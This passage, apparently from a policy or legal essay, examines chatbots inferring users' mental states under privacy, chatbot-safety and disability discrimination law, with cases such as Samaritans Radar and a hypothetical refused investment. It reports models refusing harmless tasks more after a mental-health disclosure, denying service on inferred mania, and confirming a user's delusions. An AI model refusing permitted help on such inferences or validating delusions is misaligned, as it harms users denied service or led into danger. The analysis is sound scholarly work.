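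Samaritans suspended Radar after nine days and closed it permanently in March 2015. Critics, including people from the mental health community on Twitter, objected that nobody had notified the people being monitored or asked for their consent. They feared that people would censor their tweets, and that bullies could sign up for the alerts, because recipients enrolled themselves. These complaints didn't come from a survey, so they don't show what share of users objected, but they do suggest that people care who receives an alert and who chose the recipient.

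Samaritans argued that the tweets were public and that it did not control the data. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), rejected both arguments in a letter reproduced in the Information Rights and Wrongs blog post *ICO* (2015). Samaritans had decided what the app did and stored Twitter IDs, flagged tweets and a count of flags for each person. The ICO thought that an email from a respected charity would carry more weight than the tweet alone, and that people were unlikely to expect their tweets to trigger one. It also cited media reports that only 4% of alerts were genuine, and questioned whether processing with such a low success rate could be fair. It concluded that the app was unlikely to comply with the Data Protection Act then in force, but knew of no complaint that anyone had suffered damage.

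Under the ICO's reasoning, a low positive predictive value can be a legal problem as well as a practical one. Samaritans had also argued that the scanning protected people's vital interests. Information Rights and Wrongs' *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (2014) replied that this ground covers matters of life and death, such as giving a hospital a road accident victim's medical history. Scanning thousands of people in case one of them is in danger is much harder to defend as necessary.

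### Facebook's suicide detection

Facebook began using machine learning to find suicidal posts in 2017. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) reports that early versions raised too many false alarms over remarks like wanting to die of homework. The engineers made progress by training the system on posts that users had reported as suicidal but reviewers had judged harmless. The system also used the day and time and friends' comments, since "Tell me where you are" suggested more urgency than "I'm here for you".

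A trained reviewer checked each flag and could send the person support options or, in serious cases, contact the local authorities. By September 2018 the automated detection had led to more than 1,000 wellness checks with first responders. Becker's Hospital Review's *Here's why Facebook's suicide-screening tool is used in the US* quotes a later statement by Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. Neither figure shows how many of these people were in danger.

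Facebook's suicide alert system could bring the police to the home of someone who had never specifically agreed to the screening. The company did not offer the system in the EU. WIRED's *Facebook's suicide alert tool isn't coming to the EU* reports that a spokesperson attributed this to local sensitivity and did not mention data protection law. Becker's Hospital Review attributes the system's absence to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In VICE News' *Facebook legally can't roll out its suicide prevention AI in Europe*, the lawyer Ashley Winton argued that inferring depression would require explicit consent.

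### When an inference becomes health data

A Facebook engineer told Card that the team was not trying to make a mental health diagnosis, but a flag may still be health data under the GDPR. Article 9 forbids organisations from processing data that reveal a person's physical or mental health unless an exception applies, and the EU Court of Justice has broadly interpreted the categories of data the article covers.

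Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required certain officials to declare their interests online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The name could reveal the official's sexual orientation, and the Court held that Article 9 protects data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. In C-252/21 (2023), a case about Meta, the Court held that the prohibition in Article 9 applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company set out to learn it. Case C-21/23 (2024) concerned a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon. The Court held that a probable link to the customer's health was enough to make the orders health data, even when the medicine needed no prescription and the customer might have been buying it for someone else.

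None of these cases concerned a chatbot, but they make it likely that a stored flag for suicidal ideation is health data, even if the flag is wrong. A vaguer label such as "may need resources" would probably count too, because it also suggests something about the user's health.

The exceptions in Article 9 fit background scanning poorly:

- Explicit consent requires a clear statement from the user, which accepting general terms does not provide.
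- The exception for vital interests applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and most people who are typing are capable.
- Another covers data that people have manifestly made public, but a chat is private.
- An exception for substantial public interest needs a basis in EU or national law.

On a strict reading, a chatbot needs one of these exceptions even to answer a user who writes "I want to die", and critics can fairly call such a rule too broad. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Simplification that Delivers* (2026) argues that reading the category too broadly diverts companies' limited compliance resources from the risks that matter to people. But a rule that protected only explicit statements would leave out the inferences people are least able to foresee.

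Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* describes a European Commission draft that would have limited the definition of sensitive data to information that "directly reveals" a fact such as a person's health. The final proposal of November 2025 dropped the change, as Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*. The package would still let some sensitive data remain in AI systems if removing it would take disproportionate effort. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, says this would weaken protection for explicit and inferred data. Lobbying over the definition continued in June 2026.

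Article 22 adds a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Showing a helpline banner almost certainly has no such effects, but calling the police automatically probably would. Human review can take a decision outside Article 22 only if the reviewer actually makes the decision. In C-634/21 (2023) the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision because lenders relied heavily on it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the same package would replace the Article 22 right with a provision on when organisations may make such decisions.

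In the United States, Washington State's My Health My Data Act (2023) covers mental health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning, and treats inferring as a form of collecting. A company needs consent to collect such data unless collecting it is necessary to provide a service the consumer requested. Sharing the data requires separate consent, with the same exception. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

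### Why the AI Act leaves out plain text

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour. According to the non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, this definition covers inferences from keystrokes but not from written text. The guidelines also exclude physical states such as fatigue. The table applies these distinctions to the states considered here.

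| Inference | Emotion recognition under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Despair from the words of a message | No, because text is not biometric |
| Sadness from typing rhythm | Yes |
| Tiredness from typing rhythm | No, because fatigue is a physical state |
| Mania from the voice | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because neither the Act nor the guidelines distinguish mood from emotion, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out. The line between words and typing is odd for mental states, since a person's sentences usually reveal far more about despair than their typing rhythm does.

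The EU AI Act bans the use of biometric systems to infer emotions in workplaces and education, and classes such systems as high-risk elsewhere. The ban has a narrow exception for medical and safety reasons, but the European Commission says a system for detecting depression or burnout among staff or students would remain prohibited. A European school that scanned students' essays for signs of despair would not break the ban, because text is not biometric data, but the GDPR would still apply.

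The Act separately prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort a person's behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. Inferring a vulnerability therefore does not by itself breach this ban.

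The guidelines describe disability as a long-term impairment. Bipolar disorder would probably qualify, but two sleepless nights would not, and the guidelines also exclude loneliness. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation could apply in those cases. It can cover a well-being chatbot that steers users into dangerous activities, even if the provider didn't intend this, when the provider failed to take appropriate preventive measures. That gives companies some reason to notice when a user is vulnerable.

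### Laws that require detection

New York requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect and address expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm, and to refer the user to a crisis service when they detect any (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The requirement took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025).

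California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), has applied since January 2026. An operator must have a protocol that keeps the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. To do that, the operator has to recognise those users, and the law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". People injured by a violation can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

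From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referral notices they issued. An earlier version required them to report how many times they had detected suicidal ideation, according to a California Legislature analysis. The number of notices is a more accurate measure of what operators did, but it still can't show how many users were suicidal.

Two newer laws, which take effect in January 2027, go further than California's (Gluck, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Oregon's requires evidence-based detection of suicidal intent as well as ideation, and "additional intervention", which it does not define, if the user continues to express either after a referral. Washington's requires "reasonable methods" of detection and includes eating disorders. By June 2026, eleven states had passed chatbot laws, four of which cover general conversational services as well as companions (Eichen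 and Leong, *Chatbot laws*, 2026). Nebraska's and Idaho's take effect in July 2027 (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Connecticut and Rhode Island also require protocols for threats to other people (MultiState, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

These American duties centre on suicide and self-harm, not on psychosis, mania or lack of sleep. China's rules for services that offer ongoing emotional interaction, in force since 15 July 2026, are broader. Xinhua (2026) reports that they require platforms to detect emotional distress. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says that a provider must calm a user who shows extreme emotions and encourage them to seek help. If the provider detects a threat to life or a major loss of property, it must promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. A manic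 user selling everything they own might meet that test. Users in China give an emergency contact when they register, as part of the service agreement, whereas OpenAI makes this optional.

### Where the duties collide

Washington State's chatbot law will soon require operators to identify suicidal users, while its health data law restricts inferring that someone is suicidal. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that individuals can sue under either law. A user might sue under the chatbot law if the operator never showed them a helpline number, or under the health data law if the operator flagged them as suicidal and shared that flag without their consent.

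An operator has a good argument that detection is necessary for the service the user requested, because it can't lawfully offer the chatbot without detection. The argument for keeping a record of the flag under the user's name is much weaker. Washington requires operators to publish how many referrals they made, and California and Oregon forbid personal information in operators' reports. An operator could recognise the message, show the helpline number, add one to its count of referrals and delete the flag.

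Operators have legal reasons to keep more data. Oregon's rule about users who continue to express suicidal thoughts requires the system to keep a record of the first referral for at least a while. A company facing $1,000 per violation will want proof that it showed the notice. But California's SB 243 adds to operators' duties under other laws without relieving them of any, so they must still follow privacy law.

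China's rules require providers to get the user's explicit consent before sharing chat data with third parties, unless the law provides otherwise. The legal duty to call an emergency contact falls under that exception. An earlier draft, described by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), had providers assess users' emotions "so long as user privacy is protected", which left companies to resolve the conflict between assessment and privacy.

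If a company runs one classifier worldwide, New York's statute does not justify scanning a user in Paris, because legal obligations count under the GDPR only if they come from EU or member-state law. The company could ask European users for explicit consent when they open an account, as a separate choice that they can refuse and still use the chatbot. Some users at risk would refuse, and would then depend on the chatbot to detect the risk while replying.

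Checking that detection works also conflicts with privacy, because reviewers can find missed cases only by reading conversations that the classifier did not flag. California's demand for evidence seems to encourage more rigorous testing, which requires companies to read more private conversations. Reading only the conversations of users who consent, as in the Ash audit, respects people's choices but may leave out those who are most guarded about what they write.

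## Unequal treatment and disability discrimination law

Privacy law limits what a company may infer and store about users' minds, while disability discrimination law limits how the company may treat people because of those inferences. Discrimination law can protect people the company wrongly judges to be ill as well as people who are ill. Experiments show that models treat some users differently when given information about a condition. The size of the effect varies widely, and most of the experiments involve conditions the user has stated.

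### When users state a condition

Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave eight models 176 harmful tasks to carry out with software tools, along with harmless versions of the same tasks. Each task came in three forms: alone, after a short bio of a project coordinator who likes films and travel, and after the same bio with the sentence "I have a mental health condition" added. The table gives refusal rates for four of the models.

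| Model | Tasks | No bio | Bio | Bio and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Harmless | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Harmful | 94.3% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Harmless | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Harmful | 88.6% | 90.3% | 92.0% |
| GPT 5.2 | Harmless | 11.4% | 15.3% | 15.9% |
| GPT 5.2 | Harmful | 48.9% | 52.8% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | Harmless | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
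| DeepSeek 3.2 | Harmful | 47.7% | 56.8% | 61.9% |

Opus 4.5's refusal rate on harmless tasks was 18 percentage points higher with the disclosure than with no bio, but more than half of that rise came from the remarks about work and films. The sentence about mental health added 8 points. Neither this increase nor the sentence's effect on any other model, for harmless or harmful tasks, was statistically significant after Yildirim corrected for testing eight models. On average across the eight models, the sentence raised refusal rates by about two points on each kind of task.

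There are still signs of a small real effect. All eight models did worse on the harmless tasks after the disclosure, by 0.7 to 6.2 points. In a smaller test on three models, disclosing a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect, so the models may react to mental health in particular. But the harmless tasks closely resemble harmful ones, and Opus 4.5 refused over a quarter of them even without a bio, so the results are a poor guide to how models handle requests for a recipe or a spreadsheet.

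Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, found much larger effects on advice. They collected 345,000 answers from six models, all now old, by asking them to choose between two options in everyday dilemmas. One dilemma was whether someone tired after work should join colleagues for drinks. When the user said they were autistic, Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining social invitations 74.4% of the time, compared with 15.5% when the user did not mention autism. Across the six models, disclosure made this advice about 2.4 times as likely.

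Disclosing autism also made most of the models more likely to favor familiar choices and less likely to favor dates and confrontations. It had little effect in other dilemmas, such as whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth. The difference was significant in only half of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype tested.

None of these dilemmas has a correct answer, so a difference in advice is not necessarily a fault. An autistic person who finds noisy bars exhausting may be glad to hear that they can stay at home. Wohn and colleagues interviewed 11 autistic adults, some of whom found the advice affirming, while others found it infantilising. One objected that it "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody".

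Unequal treatment may be milder for mental health conditions than for other disabilities. *AccessEval* (2025) found that models' answers got worse when a question mentioned a disability, but on most measures the drop was smaller for mental and behavioural conditions. The paper suggests that training has made models more cautious on these subjects.

### When the model has to infer it

Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Too Much Into It?*, tested a case halfway between disclosure and inference. Simulated users described symptoms of depression or social anxiety without naming a diagnosis, then asked eight models to explain an ambiguous social encounter. The encounter was the same with or without symptoms. The share of negative explanations was 30% when users mentioned no symptoms, 39% when they described symptoms of depression, and 34% when they described symptoms of social anxiety.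 When users mentioned symptoms, the models also spoke slightly better of them and offered more emotional support.

A person who mentions low mood may get a gloomier explanation of a friend's silence than someone else would, even though there is no more evidence for it. This is worrying because depressed people already tend to interpret such events negatively, although the study did not measure any effect on users.

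*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) comes closest to testing a state that the user never mentions. It compared simulated conversations with explicit signs of psychosis to ones in which the user was vague or covert. The models were less protective when the illness was harder to see. Their average score for offering safety interventions was 2.89 in the explicit conversations and 1.55 in the covert ones, where they also confirmed delusions more. These results don't show whether a model that suspects psychosis would give the user worse help with an unrelated task, such as taxes.

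To test whether a model treats users differently based on their apparent mental states, researchers could write pairs of conversations in which one user seems manic and the other merely pleased, have both make the same ordinary request, and compare the answers. Nobody seems to have published such a test. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) examined inferred political views, and it warns that users may not know a model has profiled them or changed its answers. This makes discrimination claims harder to bring in practice, because people rarely sue over treatment they don't know about.

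It would also be hard to say which differences count as errors, because no standard yet exists for when a model should infer a user's state and when it should take their words at face value. *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of when models refer users to professional help, points out that judging some replies requires such a standard.

### Who counts as disabled under the ADA

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 is the main US law against disability discrimination, and its Title III covers private businesses that serve the public. Under the Justice Department's regulations (eCFR, *§ 36.105 Definition of “disability”*), a person has a disability if they have an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, have a record of such an impairment, or are "regarded as" having an impairment.

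The regulation lists bipolar disorder, schizophrenia and major depressive disorder among the conditions that will virtually always qualify as an actual disability. An illness that comes and goes counts if it would be substantially limiting when active, so a person with bipolar disorder has a disability even in a year when they are well.

A person counts as "regarded as" disabled if a business takes a prohibited action against them because of an impairment it perceives, whether or not the impairment exists. According to federal employment guidance reproduced by Corada, this is because Congress thought that mistaken beliefs, fears and myths about disability are often as disabling as impairments. A healthy user whom a chatbot wrongly classifies as psychotic could therefore bring a claim.

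An exclusion covers impairments that are both minor and transitory, meaning that they last or should last six months or less. The business has to prove both, and the test is objective, so a sincere belief that the problem was trivial isn't enough. A manic episode may well end within six months, but mania is not minor, so the exclusion would rarely help a company that refused someone service because it thought they were manic.

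Ordinary tiredness after two sleepless nights probably isn't an impairment, because an impairment has to be a disorder or condition. Even if it were one, it would be transitory and minor. Chronic insomnia has a much better chance of qualifying, because the regulation lists sleeping as a major life activity. Suicidal thoughts are a symptom rather than a disorder, so a company could argue that it had reacted to danger rather than an impairment, but a court might well respond that the company had assumed the user was mentally ill.

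A stored flag could itself bring someone under the law's protection, because having a "record" of an impairment includes having been misclassified as having one. If a company's files wrongly list someone as bipolar, that person may qualify for protection because of that error. No court appears to have applied this rule to a chatbot's memory or an account flag.

The ADA gives people less protection against decisions based on a predicted impairment than against those based on a perceived current one. In 2019, two federal appeals courts held in employment cases that rejecting someone because they might later develop an impairment does not count as regarding them as disabled. In one case, *Shell v. BNSF Railway*, a railway feared that a man's weight would lead to illness. The law firm Constangy nevertheless argues that employers who used AI to predict which workers will develop dementia would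 probably violate the ADA. On the courts' reasoning, a chatbot's operator faces more legal risk if the chatbot treats a user as manic now than if it treats them as likely to become manic next month.

### Whether an online chatbot is covered

Title III applies to a "place of public accommodation", and American courts disagree about whether a business with no physical premises can be one. According to the law firm BCLP, the Third, Sixth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits require a connection to a physical location, while the First and Seventh do not. In *Mejia v. High Brew Coffee* (2024), a federal judge in New York held that a stand-alone website selling coffee was not covered. Launey (2025) reports that a federal court in Minnesota, where the circuit's appeals court had not ruled on the question, held that another web-only business was covered.

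The Supreme Court has not decided whether the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers businesses that operate only online. In 2019 it declined to hear Domino's appeal over its website and app, but Domino's also has physical restaurants. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Passes On Domino’s ADA Website Case* (2019) concludes that the Court will not weigh in until it gets a case about a web-only or app-only business.

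A general-purpose chatbot could be that case. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, in the Ninth Circuit, where the location requirement would probably defeat a claim about a purely online service. The requirement might not protect a bank or pharmacy that uses a chatbot to serve customers of its branches, because the chatbot would then be connected to a physical place.

State law may fill part of the gap. But according to Reiter and Mazanec (2026) in *Advertising Law Tool Kit*, a California appeal court decided that neither the ADA nor state law treats a website as a public accommodation if the company behind it operates only online. Troutman (2022) reports that the court was unwilling to assume that Congress had meant to include digital retailers, given its long inaction. However, that case was about a website that a blind customer could not use. California's Unruh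 Civil Rights Act also forbids businesses to discriminate intentionally, and designing a product to refuse users based on beliefs about their mental illness looks more intentional than coding a web page badly. National Law Review notes that the judge in the High Brew case left open whether New York's state and city laws apply to web-only businesses.

National Law Review's *ADA Website Accessibility Claim Dismissed as Moot Based on Retailer’s Remediation Efforts* (2026) explains that private plaintiffs who win under Title III itself can obtain court orders against future violations but not damages for past ones. A company can end a case by fixing the problem, as the retailer in that article did.

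### What the ADA rules would forbid

If a court treated a chatbot as a public accommodation, the general rules in eCFR would prohibit the company from denying someone a service, or giving them a worse one, on the basis of disability. The company could offer a separate service only if that was necessary to make the service as effective for disabled people as for others.

A helpline banner would probably comply with these rules, because the user keeps everything they had before. Moving a user to a different model is less likely to comply. The user may lose nothing if the second model is more careful and just as capable. But if it refuses to discuss the user's novel, for example, the service is worse, and the company would need to show either that disability was not the reason or that the separate service was necessary.

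The company would probably say that it responded to a message, not to a disability. A rule such as "end the conversation if the user reports hearing voices" applies to everyone, but it mostly affects people with psychotic disorders. eCFR's *Subpart C—Specific Requirements* prohibits a business from applying criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" disabled people unless the criteria are necessary for providing the service. A plaintiff would not have to prove that the company meant to exclude anyone.

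Safety is the obvious justification for unequal treatment. The regulations permit requirements that are necessary for safe operation, but these must be based on actual risks, not on "speculation, stereotypes, or generalizations about individuals with disabilities". The claim that people in manic episodes often waste money is true but still a generalisation, whereas a user's statement that he will sell his house tonight is evidence about that user.

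A flag is somewhere in between, because it comes from the individual's own words but its meaning depends on the outcomes for other people who wrote similar messages. If only 12% of a system's flags are right, a company that refuses service to everyone flagged is mostly refusing people who are well. The regulations set no minimum probability, and no court appears to have said how accurate a classifier must be before a company can rely on it.

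A separate exception allows a business to exclude someone who poses a direct threat to the health or safety of others. The business must assess the person individually, considering how likely and how severe the injury is and whether a reasonable change to its practices would reduce the risk. The exception covers a user who threatens to kill a neighbour, but not one who is a danger only to himself. Employment law protects workers less in this respect. In *Chevron v. Echazabal* (2002), the Supreme Court allowed employers to turn away a person whose own health the job would endanger. A chatbot company that excluded suicidal users for their own safety would have to rely on the general rule about safety requirements instead of the direct threat exception.

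The regulations also do not require a disabled person to accept an accommodation they do not want, and a business that runs a separate programme for disabled people may not exclude them from the ordinary one. A user who had told a chatbot about her bipolar disorder could argue that these rules let her switch off a gentler mode and return to the normal service. The company could reply that the mode is a safety measure for all users, not an accommodation. This question also seems undecided.

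The ADA can require different treatment as well as forbid it. Businesses must make reasonable modifications to their practices when disabled people need them, unless a modification would fundamentally alter the service. But they owe no modification to someone who is only "regarded as" disabled. A healthy user whom the system has wrongly flagged could therefore object to a refusal, but couldn't demand a modification.

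*Dudley v. Hannaford Bros.* (2003) shows how modifying a policy can correct a mistaken inference. A clerk in a Maine supermarket refused to sell wine coolers to a man who seemed drunk because a car accident had affected his speech and walk. He explained this to the manager, but the store had a policy of never reconsidering such refusals. The First Circuit agreed that the store had violated the ADA by refusing to modify that policy. The clerk's suspicion was understandable, and the store could have avoided liability by listening to the man's explanation. A chatbot would make the same mistake as the store if it inferred mania and then treated every denial as a further symptom.

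### The UK Equality Act

The Equality Act 2010 applies in England, Wales and Scotland; Northern Ireland has separate legislation. The Act covers anyone who provides a service to the public, whether or not they charge for it or have physical premises. Britain therefore has no real counterpart to the American dispute over online businesses, though a company based abroad might still contest whether the Act applies to it.

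The Act's definition of disability is narrower in one respect, because the impairment must have a substantial and long-term adverse effect on a person's ability to carry out normal day-to-day activities. An effect is long-term if it has lasted or is likely to last at least 12 months, or is likely to last for the rest of the person's life. If an effect stops but is likely to recur, it counts as continuing. Bipolar disorder usually meets this test, but a single manic episode may not if it is unlikely to recur.

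Direct discrimination under section 13 means treating someone less favourably "because of a protected characteristic". The section does not require the person to have the characteristic themselves, so it covers people whom the discriminator wrongly believes to be disabled. The leading case is *Chief Constable of Norfolk v Coffey* (2019). Lisa Coffey, a police officer with slight hearing loss, had worked on the front line without difficulty. Norfolk police turned down her transfer because they feared she would end up on restricted duties. The Court of Appeal held that this was discrimination because of a perceived disability. It was enough that the force believed she had a condition with the features in the Act's definition, even if it did not think of her as "disabled" in the legal sense.

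For chatbots, the test depends on what the system inferred about the user. An inference that a user has bipolar disorder describes a long-term condition, but an inference that the user is manic tonight might not. A company is therefore less exposed to liability if its system records only a present state than if it infers a diagnosis. The Coffey ruling also covers some fears that a condition will get worse, because the Act has a special rule for progressive conditions. In this respect it protects people against predictions better than the American employment rulings do.

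A company can't justify direct disability discrimination with a good reason or a kind motive. But the user must have been treated worse than someone in similar circumstances without the disability would have been. If the chatbot would have refused anyone who wrote the same messages, the claim will probably fail.

Section 15 covers that situation by forbidding unfavourable treatment because of "something arising in consequence of" a person's disability, such as behaviour that an illness causes. It requires no comparison with how anyone else is treated, but it protects only people who actually have a disability. The company has a defence if it can show that its treatment was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, or that it did not know of the disability and could not reasonably have been expected to know.

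The third relevant duty is to make reasonable adjustments when a practice puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage. Service providers owe this duty to disabled people in general and have to plan for it before anyone complains. For example, if a chatbot company's automatic refusals mostly affected people with mental illness, it might have to let flagged users ask for a review. The Act does not require a provider to change the fundamental nature of its service.

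### When a flag becomes knowledge

A company that has never looked for mental illness can plausibly say that it did not know of a user's disability, but this is harder for a company that has detected the illness. British courts have held that, under section 15, this defence fails if the company knew the facts that make up the disability, even if it did not know the diagnosis or realise that the illness had caused the behaviour it objected to.

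A single flag is weak evidence of knowledge because it may well be wrong, and even a correct one seldom shows that a condition is long-term. A chatbot's stored record of three apparent manic episodes in a year, or of a user mentioning lithium, is stronger evidence. Under British employment guidance, employers who have grounds to suspect a disability should make reasonable enquiries. A court might similarly expect a chatbot with strong grounds for suspicion to ask the user before acting against them, but no court appears to have decided this.

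British service providers owe a duty to make adjustments whether or not they know of a particular disabled customer, so detecting a user's disability does not create that duty. Detection can make a failure to adjust harder to excuse, because the company can no longer say it did not foresee the problem. In the United States, courts generally expect the customer to ask for a modification unless the need is obvious. If a system had identified the need, that might make it obvious to the company, even if no employee had read the conversation.

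These rules give companies some reason not to look for signs of disability in users. The section 15 defence limits that incentive, because it also depends on what a company could reasonably have been expected to know. A company would struggle to argue that nobody could have noticed a user's mania if its competitors all detect mania, or if references to mania appear in its own model's reasoning.

Failing to recognize a user's mental state can also create legal risk. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a suit in San Francisco by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* (So, 2026) describes what seems to be the same case, reportedly the first complaint to focus on OpenAI's effect on disabled people. The suit alleges that the chatbot caused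 harm by going along with a user it should have handled more carefully, rather than by restricting him too much. In a case like this, a record that the system had flagged the user could help prove what the company knew.

### Refusing to help with an investment

Suppose Tom asks a chatbot at 3 a.m. to help him put all his savings into a friend's start-up. He writes quickly, mentions he has hardly slept this week, and says he has never felt better. The chatbot infers that he is manic, refuses to discuss the investment then or later, and advises him to see a doctor. Tom may have bipolar disorder and be in a manic episode, or he may be well, excited and short of sleep.

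| Claim | Tom has bipolar disorder | Tom is well |
|---|---|---|
| ADA: denial of service | Possible, as an actual disability | Possible, as "regarded as" disabled |
| ADA: reasonable modification | Possible | No, if he is only "regarded as" disabled |
| Equality Act: direct discrimination | Possible | Possible, if the system believed he had a long-term illness |
| Equality Act: section 15 | Possible, unless a defence applies | No |
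| Equality Act: reasonable adjustments | Possible | No |

In the United States, Tom's first problem would be that courts disagree about whether the ADA covers online businesses. His claim would probably fail in the Ninth Circuit. In the First Circuit it might continue, and he would have a fairly strong argument that the company had denied him a service because of a perceived impairment. The exclusion for transitory and minor impairments would not help the company much. Nor would the direct threat exception, because Tom was endangering his own savings, not anyone else's health or safety.

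The company might say that it was only referring Tom to someone better qualified. The ADA rules on specialists allow a referral if the business would make a similar one for a person without a disability who wanted the same service. But Tom wanted help with an investment, which a doctor doesn't provide. Referring him to a financial adviser would fit the rule better, if the chatbot did the same for other customers with the same request.

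The company's best argument is that mania was not the reason for the refusal. If its chatbot declines to help anyone put all their savings into one unlisted company, it treated Tom like everybody else. This argument fails if the chatbot would have helped a calm user at noon with the same plan. A human manager can deny having thought about a customer's illness, but the chatbot's logs could be decisive evidence, because the model may have written "the user appears to be manic" just before refusing.

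In Britain, that sentence might not be enough to establish direct discrimination, because it describes a present state rather than a lasting condition. Judges also ask what was in the decision-maker's mind, consciously or not. No court appears to have decided how to apply this question to a language model, or when a company is responsible for a belief that none of its staff held.

If Tom is ill, section 15 suits his case better, since the chatbot refused because of behaviour that came from his illness. The company could say that it didn't know he had a long-term condition, and if it had only that night's conversation to go on, it might be right. If he had told the chatbot about his diagnosis in an earlier conversation that it could still draw on, this defence would probably fail. The company would then have to show that the refusal was proportionate.

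Protecting a person from losing everything during an episode is surely a legitimate aim. A permanent refusal seems to go further than that aim requires, because the chatbot could have explained the risks, suggested that Tom sleep before sending any money, and offered to go through the company's accounts with him the next day. A court could easily find that response proportionate and the refusal disproportionate. Unlike under Title III, Tom could claim damages if he won, including for injury to his feelings.

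If Tom is well, British law protects him from a system that refuses him help because it wrongly infers that he has bipolar disorder, but perhaps not from one that wrongly infers that he is manic this week. This is odd, because both systems refuse him the same help for much the same reason.

### Students judged suicidal

The nearest precedents come from American universities that removed students they considered suicidal. In 2004 Jordan Nott, a student at George Washington University, sought hospital treatment for depression. The university barred him from his dormitory and charged him with breaking its rule against endangering behaviour. He sued, and they settled in 2006. That year Hunter College in New York paid $65,000 to a student who had overdosed, called for help, and come back from hospital to find she could not return to her room.

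Later cases led universities to change their procedures. Northern Michigan University had threatened to discipline some students if they discussed suicidal thoughts with other students. In 2018, it agreed to pay $173,500 to four students in a settlement with the Justice Department. Stanford settled a class action in 2019 by revising its involuntary leave policy to require the university to consider each student individually and look for accommodations first. Brown paid $684,000 in 2021 after the Justice Department found that the university had kept students from returning from mental health leave even though their clinicians thought they were ready.

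The Education Department used to accept that a college could exclude a student who posed a direct threat to themselves. Since 2011, the Justice Department's regulation for public universities has defined a direct threat as a threat to other people, as Title III already did for private ones. Universities can still act on a serious risk of suicide, but they have less room to remove a student for that reason alone.

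The resemblance to chatbots is clearest when a company closes someone's account or permanently refuses them a service because they seem suicidal. In both settings, an institution judges someone from what they have said and excludes them partly for their own good, which can discourage others from confiding.

A court might tolerate rougher judgments from a company than from a university, because losing a chatbot is far less serious than losing a home and a degree. But universities could meet the student and speak to their doctor, and they still had to improve their assessments. A company that acts on a classifier's score has done much less to find out whether the person is in danger. Most of the university disputes also ended in settlements, which bind nobody else and leave the legal questions open. The disputes offer little guidance on milder responses, such as showing a helpline number.

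A British case shows the opposite failure. Natasha Abrahart, a physics student at the University of Bristol, had severe social anxiety that made oral assessments extremely hard. She took her own life in April 2018, on the day she was due to take part in a presentation. In 2022 a county court found that the university had discriminated against her, partly by failing to adjust how it assessed her, and in 2024 the High Court upheld the decision. The university argued that it had lacked medical evidence of a disability, but the High Court accepted that staff could have learned enough from what she said and did, without a diagnosis.

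## Paternalism and the wrong of presuming someone unwell

A company can obey every privacy and discrimination law and still wrong a user by treating them as unwell. If a chatbot tells a healthy, excited man that he seems manic, he may lose nothing that a court would compensate, but he can fairly complain that he never asked it to judge his mental state. The complaint may have some force even if he is ill.

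Philosophers discuss such complaints as questions of paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because the person acting believes it will do them good. By this definition, OpenAI's Trusted Contact is not paternalistic as long as the user still consents to the alert. A company that ends a conversation to avoid a lawsuit is not being paternalistic either, but that doesn't excuse it. In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg has a separate category for treating adults like children for someone else's benefit, and notes that people generally think this is blameworthy.

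### The argument for acting on an inference

The case for intervening has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some mental states impair people's choices.
2. The system has evidence that this user is in such a state.
3. A small intervention can prevent grave harm.
4. So the system may intervene without waiting for the user to ask.

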